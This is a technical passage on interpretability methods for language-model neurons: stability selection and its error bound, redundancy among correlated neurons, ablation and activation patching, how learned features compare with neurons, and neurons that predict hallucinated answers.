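$$\text{average number shared by two runs}=\bar k-\sum_j\frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)$$

With many runs, the sum is about 15 for both procedures. For A, it comes from many neurons that are almost never selected, and for B, it comes from 80 neurons that usually are. Readers can see this difference if a study lists how often each neuron was selected.

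We can also resample to test a neuron's description. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies a neuron's concept on many bootstrap samples and reports how often each concept is chosen.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turn selection frequencies into a selection method:

1. Draw a random half of the texts, without replacement.
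2. Run the lasso on that half, lowering the penalty until $q$ neurons have entered.
3. Repeat with new halves, about 100 times in total.
4. Keep the neurons that got in on at least a fraction $t$ of the halves.

They found that the results vary little for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. When there are more neurons than texts, the method takes about three times as much computing as ten-fold cross-validation.

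Its main attraction is a limit on mistakes. Let $V$ be the number of irrelevant neurons that pass the threshold. Under assumptions described below, its expected value satisfies

$$E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2t-1)\,p}$$

With $q=60$, $t=0.8$ and $p=9{,}216$, the bound is about 0.65, so we expect less than one false selection. The argument goes as follows:

1. Each run selects 60 of 9,216 neurons, or 1 in 154. Assume that an irrelevant neuron is no more likely than average to get in.
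2. Split the texts into two halves that have no texts in common. The chance that the neuron gets in on both is at most 1 in $154^2$, or about 1 in 23,600.
3. A neuron that gets in on 80% of halves misses 20% of them. Even if every miss falls in a different pair, only 40% of the pairs contain a miss. So the neuron gets in on both halves of at least 60% of pairs, which is where $2t-1$ comes from.
4. An irrelevant neuron gets in on both halves of only 1 pair in 23,600 on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that its rate reaches 60% is at most $1/(0.6\times23{,}600)$, or about 1 in 14,200.
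5. With 9,216 neurons, the expected number that do this by luck is at most $9{,}216/14{,}200\approx0.65$.

The bound gets worse quickly as $q$ increases, and at $q=200$ it is 7.2. It can be above one because it limits an expected number, not a probability, as *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) notes. A smaller $q$ would improve the bound, but the same paper recommends a $q$ large enough for every relevant variable to be selected.

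### Why correlated neurons strain the bound

The proof assumes that the texts are independent, that the lasso does no worse than random guessing, and that the irrelevant neurons are exchangeable. Exchangeable roughly means statistically alike, so that no irrelevant neuron is more likely to be selected than another. Exchangeability is hard to believe of neurons, because an irrelevant neuron that is correlated with a relevant one is much more likely to be selected than one that is correlated with nothing.

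Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example of how badly this can fail. Two uncorrelated variables have equal effects on the outcome, and a third has no effect but is equally correlated with both. If that correlation is above 0.5, the third variable is more strongly correlated with the outcome than either of the other two, and the lasso always includes it. A neuron like this would pass any threshold, and a single one would exceed the bound of 0.65. Their remedy is the randomised lasso, which randomly changes each variable's penalty in every run. In this example, it selects the third variable much less often than the two relevant ones.

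Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would like, but the bound held up well in their tests. They used real gene and DNA measurements with simulated outcomes, so they knew which variables were relevant. We don't have a similar test for a language model, because nobody knows in advance which neurons are relevant.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, drop the exchangeability assumption by changing what the bound counts. They draw the halves in pairs with no texts in common and count the neurons that pass the threshold despite having a low chance of selection on a random half. If "low" means no higher than the average of 60 in 9,216, the limit in our example is again 0.65. But this only protects against neurons selected through a fluke of sampling. The third variable in the example is selected every time, so their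 bound doesn't count it as a mistake.

Correlation can also make stability selection miss important variables. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, simulated 200 observations of 100 variables. Ten variables were noisy copies of one strong hidden signal, ten had weaker effects of their own, and 80 were noise. The lasso tends to select one copy per run, more or less at random, so it selects each copy in only about 10% of runs. It selected many of the weaker variables more often than the copies, although any copy would have been a better predictor. If we kept only variables selected in at least 80% of runs, we might drop all ten copies even though the lasso selected one of them every time. For most model sizes, stability selection predicted worse than the plain lasso in these simulations.

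### Checking for substitutes

A low selection frequency can therefore mean that a neuron is unimportant or that it has many substitutes. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* proposes two checks that take little compute, to use alongside a bootstrap test, and gives a warning level for each of the three. The hallucination neurons it selected in one model reached all three warning levels on all three datasets.

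| Check | How to do it | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap stability | Select on at least five bootstrap samples and average the Jaccard overlap | Below 0.7 |
| Correlation with unselected neurons | For each selected neuron, find its strongest correlation with any unselected one | Above 0.7 for more than about 30% of the selected neurons |
| L1 against L2 | Rank all neurons by their weights in a ridge probe, and take as many from the top as the lasso selected | Less than half of the lasso's neurons are among them |

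The paper calls these levels "empirical guidelines", and they need care. A correlation of 0.7 means that one neuron accounts for only 49% of the variance in the other, so the two are hardly interchangeable. Two neurons can also be correlated just because both follow the label. If each has a correlation of 0.84 with the label and they have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is about 0.7. Computing correlations separately within each class avoids this. Running the check on random neurons would also help, because if most neurons in the model have a partner above 0.7, we learn little about the selected ones by finding partners for them.

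The L1 and L2 rankings disagree when neurons are redundant, because ridge, like the elastic net, gives a low weight to each neuron in a large correlated group, including the one the lasso picked. The ridge ranking also depends on the ridge penalty, and as the penalty grows, it approaches a ranking by each neuron's correlation with the label.

Blicharz and Grunwald compared the lasso's sets with sets of units whose individual AUROC was high or low, and found Jaccard overlaps of 0.05 to 0.19. For four of the six generators, the AUROC sets were 4 to 13 times larger than the lasso's. With a 13-fold difference, Jaccard can't exceed 0.08 even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. The evidence of disagreement is better for GPT-2, where the sets were nearly the same size (85 and 86 units) but shared fewer than 30 units.

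### Reporting clusters

If several neurons are interchangeable, we can report the group instead of whichever member the lasso chose. Faletto and Bien group the variables into clusters, then count how often the lasso selects at least one member of each. In their simulation, the lasso selects each of ten noisy copies about 10% of the time, but it selects at least one of the ten almost every time. They then replace the cluster with an average of its members, which can predict better than any single member because averaging cancels some of the noise.

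This works only if the clusters are tight. If a cluster contained 100 unrelated neurons, each with an independent 1 in 154 chance of being selected in a run, at least one of them would be selected in about 48% of runs. Selecting neurons with shuffled labels would again give a fairer baseline.

We can also allow for substitutes when measuring overlap. Suppose one run selects neurons 1 and 3 from the earlier three-neuron example, and another selects neurons 2 and 3. The Jaccard overlap between the runs is 1/3. Bommert and Rahnenführer recommend a measure that treats very similar neurons as exchangeable. Neuron 1 can then match neuron 2, so the two runs agree completely. In one version of the measure, each neuron can match at most one other, so a single neuron can't count as a match for a whole group.

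None of these methods detects every kind of redundancy. In the comedy example, neurons P and Q together give the label exactly, as $P-2Q$. Suppose a neuron R also equals the label. Then {P, Q} and {R} contain the same information about the label, but R has a correlation of only 0.45 with P and 0 with Q, so no clustering by pairwise correlation would group them. Bommert and Rahnenführer note that every existing stability measure counts a switch between equivalent sets like these as instability.

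Members of a cluster are interchangeable only for the probe, because their output vectors may differ.

### How far ranking methods agree

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues compared six ways of ranking neurons in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023). Their "neurons" are the 768 hidden-state dimensions in each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. For each concept, such as a part of speech, they gave every method the same words, half of which had the concept, and took the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from layers 1, 6 and 12.

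Of the six methods, lasso, ridge, elastic net and the Gaussian classifier rank neurons with a probe, while Probeless uses mean differences. IoU computes the Jaccard overlap between the words on which a neuron's activation is above a cutoff and the words that have the concept. The table gives each method's average Jaccard overlap with the other methods, for parts of speech in BERT.

| Method | Average overlap |
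|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 |
| Lasso | 0.240 |
| Ridge | 0.177 |
| IoU | 0.156 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 |
| Random ranking | 0.021 |

Two sets of 50 neurons with an overlap of 0.27 share about 21 neurons. The abstract's claim that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons holds only for the best-matched pairs. Elastic net overlapped with lasso by up to 64%, which is unsurprising because they minimise almost the same objective. Its 66% overlap with Probeless in layer 1 is more interesting, since Probeless scores each neuron separately. Ridge never overlapped with any other method by more than 29%.

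A new linear probe using 50 neurons reached 97% accuracy on those selected by ridge, 95% on lasso's, 94% on Probeless's and 86% on random ones. (Fan and colleagues point out that such a probe may favour rankings that come from similar probes.) So rather different sets of neurons predict parts of speech about equally well, which is strong evidence against calling any one set *the* part-of-speech neurons.

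Agreement also depends on the layer. In all three models, lasso and elastic net agreed less with the methods' combined ranking in layer 12 than in layers 1 and 6. Fan and colleagues suspect that neurons in the last layer are highly correlated, and we'd expect the lasso's choices to be most arbitrary among such neurons.

Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons chosen by several methods are more likely to be informative. This seems reasonable, but only if the methods differ enough to make different mistakes. They acknowledge that several similar methods could outvote a better one, and three of their six methods rank neurons by the weights of a linear probe. The gated neuron from earlier, with activations of 5 or −5 on texts with the label, would rank low under those three methods and under Probeless.

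### When the mistake is stable

Suppose most of the favourable film reviews came from a website that ends each review with a row of stars, and the unfavourable ones came from a site that doesn't. A neuron that responds to stars would predict the label well. Every random half of the dataset would have the same flaw, so stability selection might select this neuron all 100 times. Different penalties and ranking methods would probably select it too. The flaw may even make the selection more stable, because a row of stars is easier to detect than praise.

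Missing negative examples cause the same problem. For example, a bootstrap sample of the paper-title dataset would contain about as few section titles as the original dataset.

Resampling can't fix this, since it only imitates drawing more texts from the same source. We'd have to repeat the selection on texts collected differently, such as reviews from a site without star ratings. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* takes a similar step, selecting neurons separately on several question-answering datasets and comparing the sets. Even then, the datasets can share a flaw. If the same automatic judge labels the answers in all of them, neurons that predict the judge's errors can be selected every time.

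## Finding out what a selected neuron responds to and does

The neuron that responds to rows of stars would pass every check so far. It predicts the label on held-out reviews, beats random neurons, and turns up in every selection. To discover the mistake, we have to look at what activates the neuron, and to learn whether the model uses it, we have to change its activation. A reasonable procedure is:

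1. Run the model over a lot of ordinary text and read examples from the whole range of the neuron's activations.
2. Calculate the neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary.
3. Measure precision and recall against the label, and read the errors.
4. Work out which next tokens the neuron's output vector makes more likely.
5. Change the activation and see what happens to the model's output.

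The first two steps need no labels, so they can reveal things that the people who built the probing dataset didn't think of.

### Reading more than the top examples

Reading the twenty or so passages that activate a neuron most is the quickest way to interpret it, but can give a badly wrong answer. The "prime factors" neuron activates on a huge variety of phrases, but Gurnee and colleagues found that in a collection of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would probably have called it a neuron for German words about beauty.

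Suppose a neuron activates on 10,000 tokens. On 100 of them, all in one German word, its activation is about 8, and on the other 9,900 it is between 1 and 6. The top 20 examples will all be German, although German accounts for only 1% of the activations. A random sample of 20 will probably miss the German word, since it will contain only 0.2 German examples on average. It is better to divide the activation range into bands, such as 0 to 2 and 2 to 4, and read some examples from each. For a gated neuron, positive and negative activations need separate bands.

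Researchers often use a language model to describe what a neuron responds to. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron from its top examples, then use only the description to guess whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new examples, half of them active and half silent. For a small, ordinary transformer trained on children's stories, the guesses were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The active examples were more likely to be strong activations than weak ones, so even this score may overstate how accurate the descriptions are.

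Some neurons seem to have one meaning, such as Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron. It has exceptions, such as French names in English text, but these are easy to understand. It is much harder to show that the neuron never responds to anything unrelated. If it also responds to something that occurs once per million tokens, a random sample of 100,000 tokens will miss it about 90% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend reading the top examples within kinds of text that are unlikely to contain much French.

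### Averaging over each token

The athlete neurons looked specific to athletes because the probing dataset contained only people's names. Gurnee and colleagues calculated each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary and found that the neurons also responded to other words connected with the athletes' sport.

These averages use every activation, so one very strong example can't dominate the list as it does in a top 20. But they can hide a response that depends on context. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on "security" when the previous word is "social" and 0 otherwise. If 5% of the occurrences of "security" follow "social", the average is 0.3, and the neuron may not seem to respond to the word.

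Splitting the averages by context can show that a neuron responds to a token only in some contexts. Many programming languages use the word "return", but Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in a 1-billion-parameter model that activates on it only in Go code. They suggest that one role of such context neurons is to help the model tell apart different uses of the same token.

### Reading the errors

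Suppose a text contains 1,000 passive verbs, and a neuron activates on all of them and on 1,000 other tokens. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. The false positives might either be closely related to passive verbs, in which case the neuron represents something broader than the label, or be a jumble of unrelated phrases. Precision is 50% in both cases, so someone has to read the false positives to find out which it is.

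Gurnee and colleagues found cases of both. A neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model activated on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. These seem to form one grammatical pattern, though not the one the label describes. The neurons for word pairs also had higher recall than precision, but their false positives were unrelated phrases.

Low recall with high precision suggests that a neuron is more specific than the label. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for verbs in general, they found a neuron that activated on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives. This neuron doesn't match a category from a grammar textbook, and there is no reason to expect a model to divide language the way people do.

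### What the neuron adds

So far we have only looked at what makes the neuron activate. Its output vector $v_i$ gives us some idea of what it does next. A language model scores each possible next token $t$ by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with a vector $e_t$ for that token. If we ignore the layers in between and the final normalisation, neuron $i$ changes the score by

$$a_i\,(e_t\cdot v_i)$$

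For example, let $v_i=(1,-2)$, and let the vectors for "The" and "the" be $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their dot products with $v_i$ are 4 and −3. When its activation is 0.5, the neuron raises the score of "The" by 2 and lowers the score of "the" by 1.5.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons like this that activate on punctuation at the end of a sentence. They raise the scores of most capitalised tokens, especially words like "Finally" and "However", and lower those of most lowercase ones. But they raise a few lowercase tokens, including "amazon" and "wordpress". This suggests that the neurons also help the model write web addresses, where a full stop comes before a lowercase word. The activating examples alone might not have revealed this.

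A neuron's inputs can suggest a different function from its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that adds "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's activations are negative when it adds "John", so we would have to project $-v_i$ to see this effect.

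The calculation is least reliable for neurons in early layers, because they may mainly affect later layers rather than the next token directly.

### Why three neurons can be better than one

When a probe does poorly with one neuron and well with three, it is tempting to conclude that the feature is in superposition. The "social security" neurons are the clearest example from Gurnee and colleagues, and invented activations show how they work:

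| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| prime factors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| magnetic field | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

No single neuron can detect "social security", since each responds more strongly to another phrase. But the sum of their activations detects it with any cutoff between 6 and 9. A token can complete only one two-word phrase, so "prime factors" and "magnetic field" can't occur at the same token. If they could, their activations would add up to 11 and look like "social security". Gurnee and colleagues argue that this exclusivity makes word pairs unusually well suited to superposition.

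As mentioned earlier, a label might instead be a union of narrower features, like "athlete", or a true combination of properties, like "living female soccer player". We would expect a different pattern of activations in each case:

| Explanation | Neurons active on a typical positive example | What else activates each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Several at once | Unrelated things |
| Union | One | Other things connected with its own part of the label |
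| Combination | All of them | Things with only one of the properties |

Co-activation is enough to identify a union. To tell superposition from a combination, we also need to know what activates each neuron when the others are inactive. A neuron that also responds to female politicians could well represent the "female" part of a combination. One that responds to "prime factors" probably doesn't represent part of any sensible definition of "athlete".

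Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which things we consider related. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron "faceted" if it responds to different things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. They admit that the distinction is subjective.

Even one clear case like "social security" doesn't prove that the layer represents more features than it has neurons, since that is a claim about the whole layer. Gurnee and colleagues support the claim with two other findings. In toy models, neurons in superposition have large input weights and large negative biases, which keep them inactive unless the evidence is strong, and the Pythia models show this pattern mainly in the first quarter of their layers. Single neurons also detected word pairs better than random mixtures of neurons did, so the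 neurons aren't just arbitrary axes.

### Ways to change an activation

None of this tells us whether the model uses the neuron. To test that, we change its activation from $a_i$ to some other value $a_i'$ and let the rest of the model run. The hidden state changes by $(a_i'-a_i)\,v_i$. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a French sentence, 0.5 on a matching English sentence, and 1 on average over all text:

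| Intervention | New activation | Change to the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: set it to zero | 0 | $-4v_i$ |
| Mean ablation: set it to its average | 1 | $-3v_i$ |
| Scaling: multiply it, here by a half | 2 | $-2v_i$ |
| Scaling, here by three | 12 | $+8v_i$ |
| Activation patching: copy the value from another input | 0.5 | $-3.5v_i$ |

Zero ablation is the simplest of these. It makes most sense when the neuron is usually near zero, so that zero means "off".

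Mean ablation removes the variation in a neuron's activation and keeps its usual level, but the result depends on which texts we average over. If a neuron is always near 4 on French text, replacing its activation with the average over French text barely changes it, so the activation still indicates that the text is French.

Patching needs a pair of inputs that differ in the property we care about and little else, but it lets us test the neuron's effect in both directions. Copying the English value into the French sentence should make the model less likely to write French, and copying the French value into the English sentence should make it more likely to.

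Gurnee and colleagues tested the French neurons with zero ablation, which sets a neuron to zero on every token. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on other text barely changed. This is good evidence that the models use the neurons for French, because general damage to the model would have affected other languages too.

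The effect may be smaller in the larger model because that model has more neurons, rather than because its French neuron is less special. The 6.9B model has about 524,000 feed-forward neurons, roughly 43 times as many as the 70M model's 12,000, and removing its French neuron had an effect 40 times smaller. With only two models, the close match may be a coincidence, but we should expect single neurons to matter less as models grow, even if their roles stay the same.

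### When a neuron has a backup

Suppose two neurons both detect French. Each adds 1 to some signal, and a neuron in a later layer responds whenever the signal is at least 1. If we remove only one of the two, the signal falls to 1 and the later neuron still responds, so testing them separately will lead us to conclude that the model uses neither. If we remove both, the signal falls to 0 and the later neuron stops responding.

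Removing neurons in groups can reveal effects that are hidden when neurons substitute for each other, but even the smallest Pythia model has more than 70 million pairs of neurons to test. The clusters of correlated neurons described earlier are a sensible place to start, although they miss neurons that substitute for each other without being correlated.

Korznikov and colleagues tested a group of neurons both by zeroing all the others and by zeroing the group itself. They built a small model in which only eight neurons per layer can be active at a time, so that each neuron has to specialise. Given the start of a story, "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Zeroing all but 11 neurons only reduced this probability to 95% of its original value, so those 11 were nearly sufficient for the prediction. Zeroing just the 11 still left 20%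 of the original value, so the other neurons could partly make up for the loss.

Larger models seem to store facts more redundantly. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. This may be why the model's answers barely changed when Gurnee and colleagues switched off individual neurons for gender and occupation. If removing one neuron has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

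### Activations that no text produces

An intervention can also have an effect that tells us little about the neuron's normal role. Imagine a neuron with an activation of 2.0 on favourable reviews and 1.8 on unfavourable ones. Its output differs by only $0.2v_i$ between the two classes, so later layers always receive a nearly constant input of about $1.9v_i$ from it. Zero ablation removes that input, which might disrupt many things, including the model's judgement of reviews, and we could easily mistake this for evidence that the neuron carries the sentiment. Mean ablation changes the hidden state by only $0.1v_i$ and might have no effect at all.

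Large scaling factors have the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues multiplied the activation of one of the 11 neurons, which seemed to represent hunger, by −5. "Eat" and "ate" became much less likely, as expected, but "spin", "point" and "wonder" became more likely. The drop in "eat" supports their interpretation of the neuron, but the rise in "spin" may just be a result of the negative activation, which no text can produce in this model because it uses ReLU. In the M-BERT experiment described earlier, Antverg and Belinkov moved their top neurons by up to eight times the gap between class averages, which may explain some of the unrelated errors.

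Mean ablation and patching use more ordinary values, but they can still create combinations of activations that never normally occur. If two neurons have the same activation on every text and we patch only one, the later layers can receive a mismatched pair that no text would produce.

One useful control is to measure something that the neuron shouldn't affect, as in the French experiment. Another is to change random neurons in the same layer by a similar amount, measured by $|a_i'-a_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$. Zeroing random neurons without matching this amount is a weak control, because many of them are already near zero. Studies that suppress hallucination neurons or edit text detectors need the same controls.

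### Learned features as an alternative

If a neuron responds to many unrelated things, it may simply be the wrong unit to select. The main alternative is to learn new units. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations $x$ as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j f_j\,d_j$$

Each $f_j$ is a learned feature, and $d_j$ is its direction. Training makes the sum close to $x$ while keeping most of the $f_j$ at zero. A transcoder has the same form, but takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output. The directions don't have to align with individual neurons, so a phrase spread over three neurons could have its own feature.

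We can run a sparse regression on learned features as well as on neurons. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether this makes better probes than ordinary methods applied directly to a model's hidden states. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and mostly used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose mean values differed most between the classes and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression.

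One study tested whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the ordinary methods improves results. It picked the best method for each task using validation data, with and without the probes among the options, and compared the results on test data. The probes were picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them made average test performance slightly worse. They also didn't help on average when there were few training examples or the classes were unbalanced. With mislabelled data, or test texts of a different type, they tended to do worse than plain logistic regression.

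This is strong evidence that learned features don't generally improve prediction. The ordinary probes read hidden states, so it doesn't show that neurons are better. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the comparison to feed-forward neurons. They kept only the strongest activations at each token, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and compared them with the features of eight transcoders. On the same 113 tasks, the neurons did at least as well as the transcoder features in every model.

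### Many learned features turn out to be neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared transcoder features directly with neurons. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were much rarer in early layers.

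These features were also more reliable than the others. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about 65,000 features each, changing only the random seed, about 13,000 features of the first had a close match in the second. Roughly three-quarters of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match. So learned features are also unstable, and most are less stable than selected neurons, because training with a different seed changes the units we select from.

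Another test measured how well a transcoder reproduces a layer's response to small changes in its input, with 1 being a perfect match. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and the other features alone scored 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced a layer with its strongest neurons plus a trained linear correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original ones than a transcoder did, although the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. They infer that some of what transcoders learn makes little difference to the model's behaviour.

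### Different measures of one meaning

Two other groups argued in late 2026 that neurons are far easier to understand than most researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) studied neurons in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

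Cammarata credits the change to better tools, newer models and a different idea of what counts as related. During training, one neuron first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining cases are like this, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples in image models.

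*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, sorts a neuron's activations into groups by context and by the reason for the activation. Most neurons have only one group, according to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

Shone and Dunlap looked at neurons' outputs instead, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the hidden state at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron doesn't count as such a case, because it adds the same thing for the password tool and the Gospel.

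These results sound as if they contradict the older evidence, but they measure different things:

| Study | What counts as evidence of one meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | The neuron activates for exactly one feature, across all text | Context neurons seem to pass, word-pair neurons fail |
| Korznikov and colleagues | A description predicts whether the neuron is active | 60.5% accuracy in an ordinary small model, 86.6% in their sparse one |
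| Shabalin and Piotrowski | A judge can tell the neuron's examples from those of other units | As good as learned features on the strongest activations, clearly worse over the whole range |
| Cammarata | One sign of the neuron has one main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | The neuron's activations form one group by context and reason | Most neurons |
| Shone and Dunlap | The neuron doesn't add two unrelated concepts at once | About 99% or more of sampled cases |

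A neuron that detects both "social security" and "prime factors" fails Gurnee and colleagues' test, but it might pass Shone and Dunlap's. The two studies also used different models. Gurnee and colleagues found superposition mostly in the early layers of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, while neuron features are most common in late layers and larger models.

Cammarata's percentage also depends on where we stop counting weak activations. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines. Cammarata calls the number only a rough indication. The Stanford researcher Chris Potts dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. That seems too harsh now that others have found related results with different methods, though the exact 90% figure deserves little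 weight.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on our vocabulary. They treat a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a neuron always form a concept, even if we have no word for it. Finding a neuron for a label is therefore a separate task from finding a label for a neuron. A neuron that activates on every tiger may look like a tiger neuron in a probing study, even if it also activates on every car.

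### The case for learned features

The best argument for learned features comes from narrow concepts. In the earlier test with 1,500 word pairs, the strongest example for the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair 75.6% of the time, while the strongest example for the chosen neuron almost never did. The transcoder is therefore much more likely to provide a unit whose activation means a specific phrase such as "social security". The gap was smaller in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons and uses only some of them at a time. There, the neurons' strongest examples contained the pair 20.1% of the time.

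Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied a prompt that asks for the translation of the Russian word for "red". Gemma 3 used three polysemantic neurons in one layer, and none was specific to red. Transcoder features that each mixed two to four neurons isolated the colour, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these features or whether the transcoder assembled them from information the model uses in another way.

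Better evidence that superposition can occur comes from a case where researchers knew the original units. Korznikov and colleagues trained a smaller, ordinary feed-forward layer to imitate the layer of their sparse model, whose neurons are easy to interpret. Each neuron in the smaller layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons. So a network with too few neurons can pack unrelated features together, even if the classic examples in image models have another explanation. It is unclear how often large language models have too few neurons in this sense.

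Learned features can also make a probe easier to inspect. When Kantamneni and colleagues probed for the phrase "living room", one of the top eight features was described as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". When they kept only the feature that a language model judged most relevant, the probe's AUROC on altered test text rose by 0.024. Readable neurons would allow the same sort of pruning, so this supports using readable units in general.

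### Why readable neurons may not explain a probe

A probe on raw activations gives a gated neuron one weight for both positive and negative activations, so both poles need a clear function for that weight to be interpretable. If Cammarata's estimate is right that 90% of poles have one, and a neuron's two poles are independent, both are clear in about 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two functions may be unrelated.

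The strength of the activations matters more, because most of the favourable results are about strong activations and a regression uses weak ones too. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on two tokens of a 400-token review and 0.1 on each of the others. The strong activations add up to 10 and the weak ones to 39.8, so the review's average comes mostly from activations that nobody has interpreted. If the weak activations also differ between favourable and unfavourable reviews, the probe may be relying on them. We can check by setting every activation below some cutoff to zero and fitting the probe again. If accuracy falls a lot, the meaning of the strong activations doesn't explain why the probe works.

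A model may also need many neurons at once, even if each is easy to read. Tigges and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts Qwen model needed only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in its chosen experts to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when the same rise was allowed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Ten readable neurons from such a model may summarize a label well and still be a small part of what the model does with the text.

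The best unit therefore depends on what we want it for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by reading what activates them and what they add, without fitting anything to labelled data. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but they worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour.

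## Neurons that predict hallucination

In December 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a tiny share of a language model's neurons predicts when its answers are false. They called these H-Neurons and claimed that the neurons also make the model too compliant and form before it is trained to follow instructions. In 2026, other groups tested some of these claims with different models, questions and labels. They could usually predict errors from the model's activations, but had much less success reducing errors by changing those activations.

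### Selecting H-Neurons

Gao and colleagues asked six models questions from TriviaQA, ten times each with random sampling. They kept a question only if the model got it right all ten times or gave a wrong answer all ten times, without declining to answer. This left 1,000 examples of each kind. Each example supplied one row of average CETT values for the answer tokens and one for the other tokens. Under the labels described earlier, there were three negative rows for every positive one.

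They then fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression. The H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights, so a higher CETT in these neurons makes the probe more likely to predict a false answer. They chose the penalty that gave the highest sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's TriviaQA score with the H-Neurons switched off. This favours sets of neurons that can be switched off without lowering the TriviaQA score much.

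Asking each question ten times and keeping only those answered consistently removes lucky guesses, but it also leaves every question with only one label. For example, a neuron might activate whenever the model names an obscure person. Models are more often wrong about obscure people, so this neuron would predict false answers even if it had nothing to do with how the model produces them. Comparing true and false answers to the same question would be a good way to check for this, but the filter removes the questions that have both.

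### How well they predict

The table shows each probe's accuracy, followed by the accuracy of a probe on the same number of random neurons. Gao and colleagues trained the probes only on TriviaQA. NQ-Open has other general-knowledge questions, BioASQ has biomedical ones, and the last column has questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine. Half of the test responses were false, so guessing would score 50%.

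| Model | Share of neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
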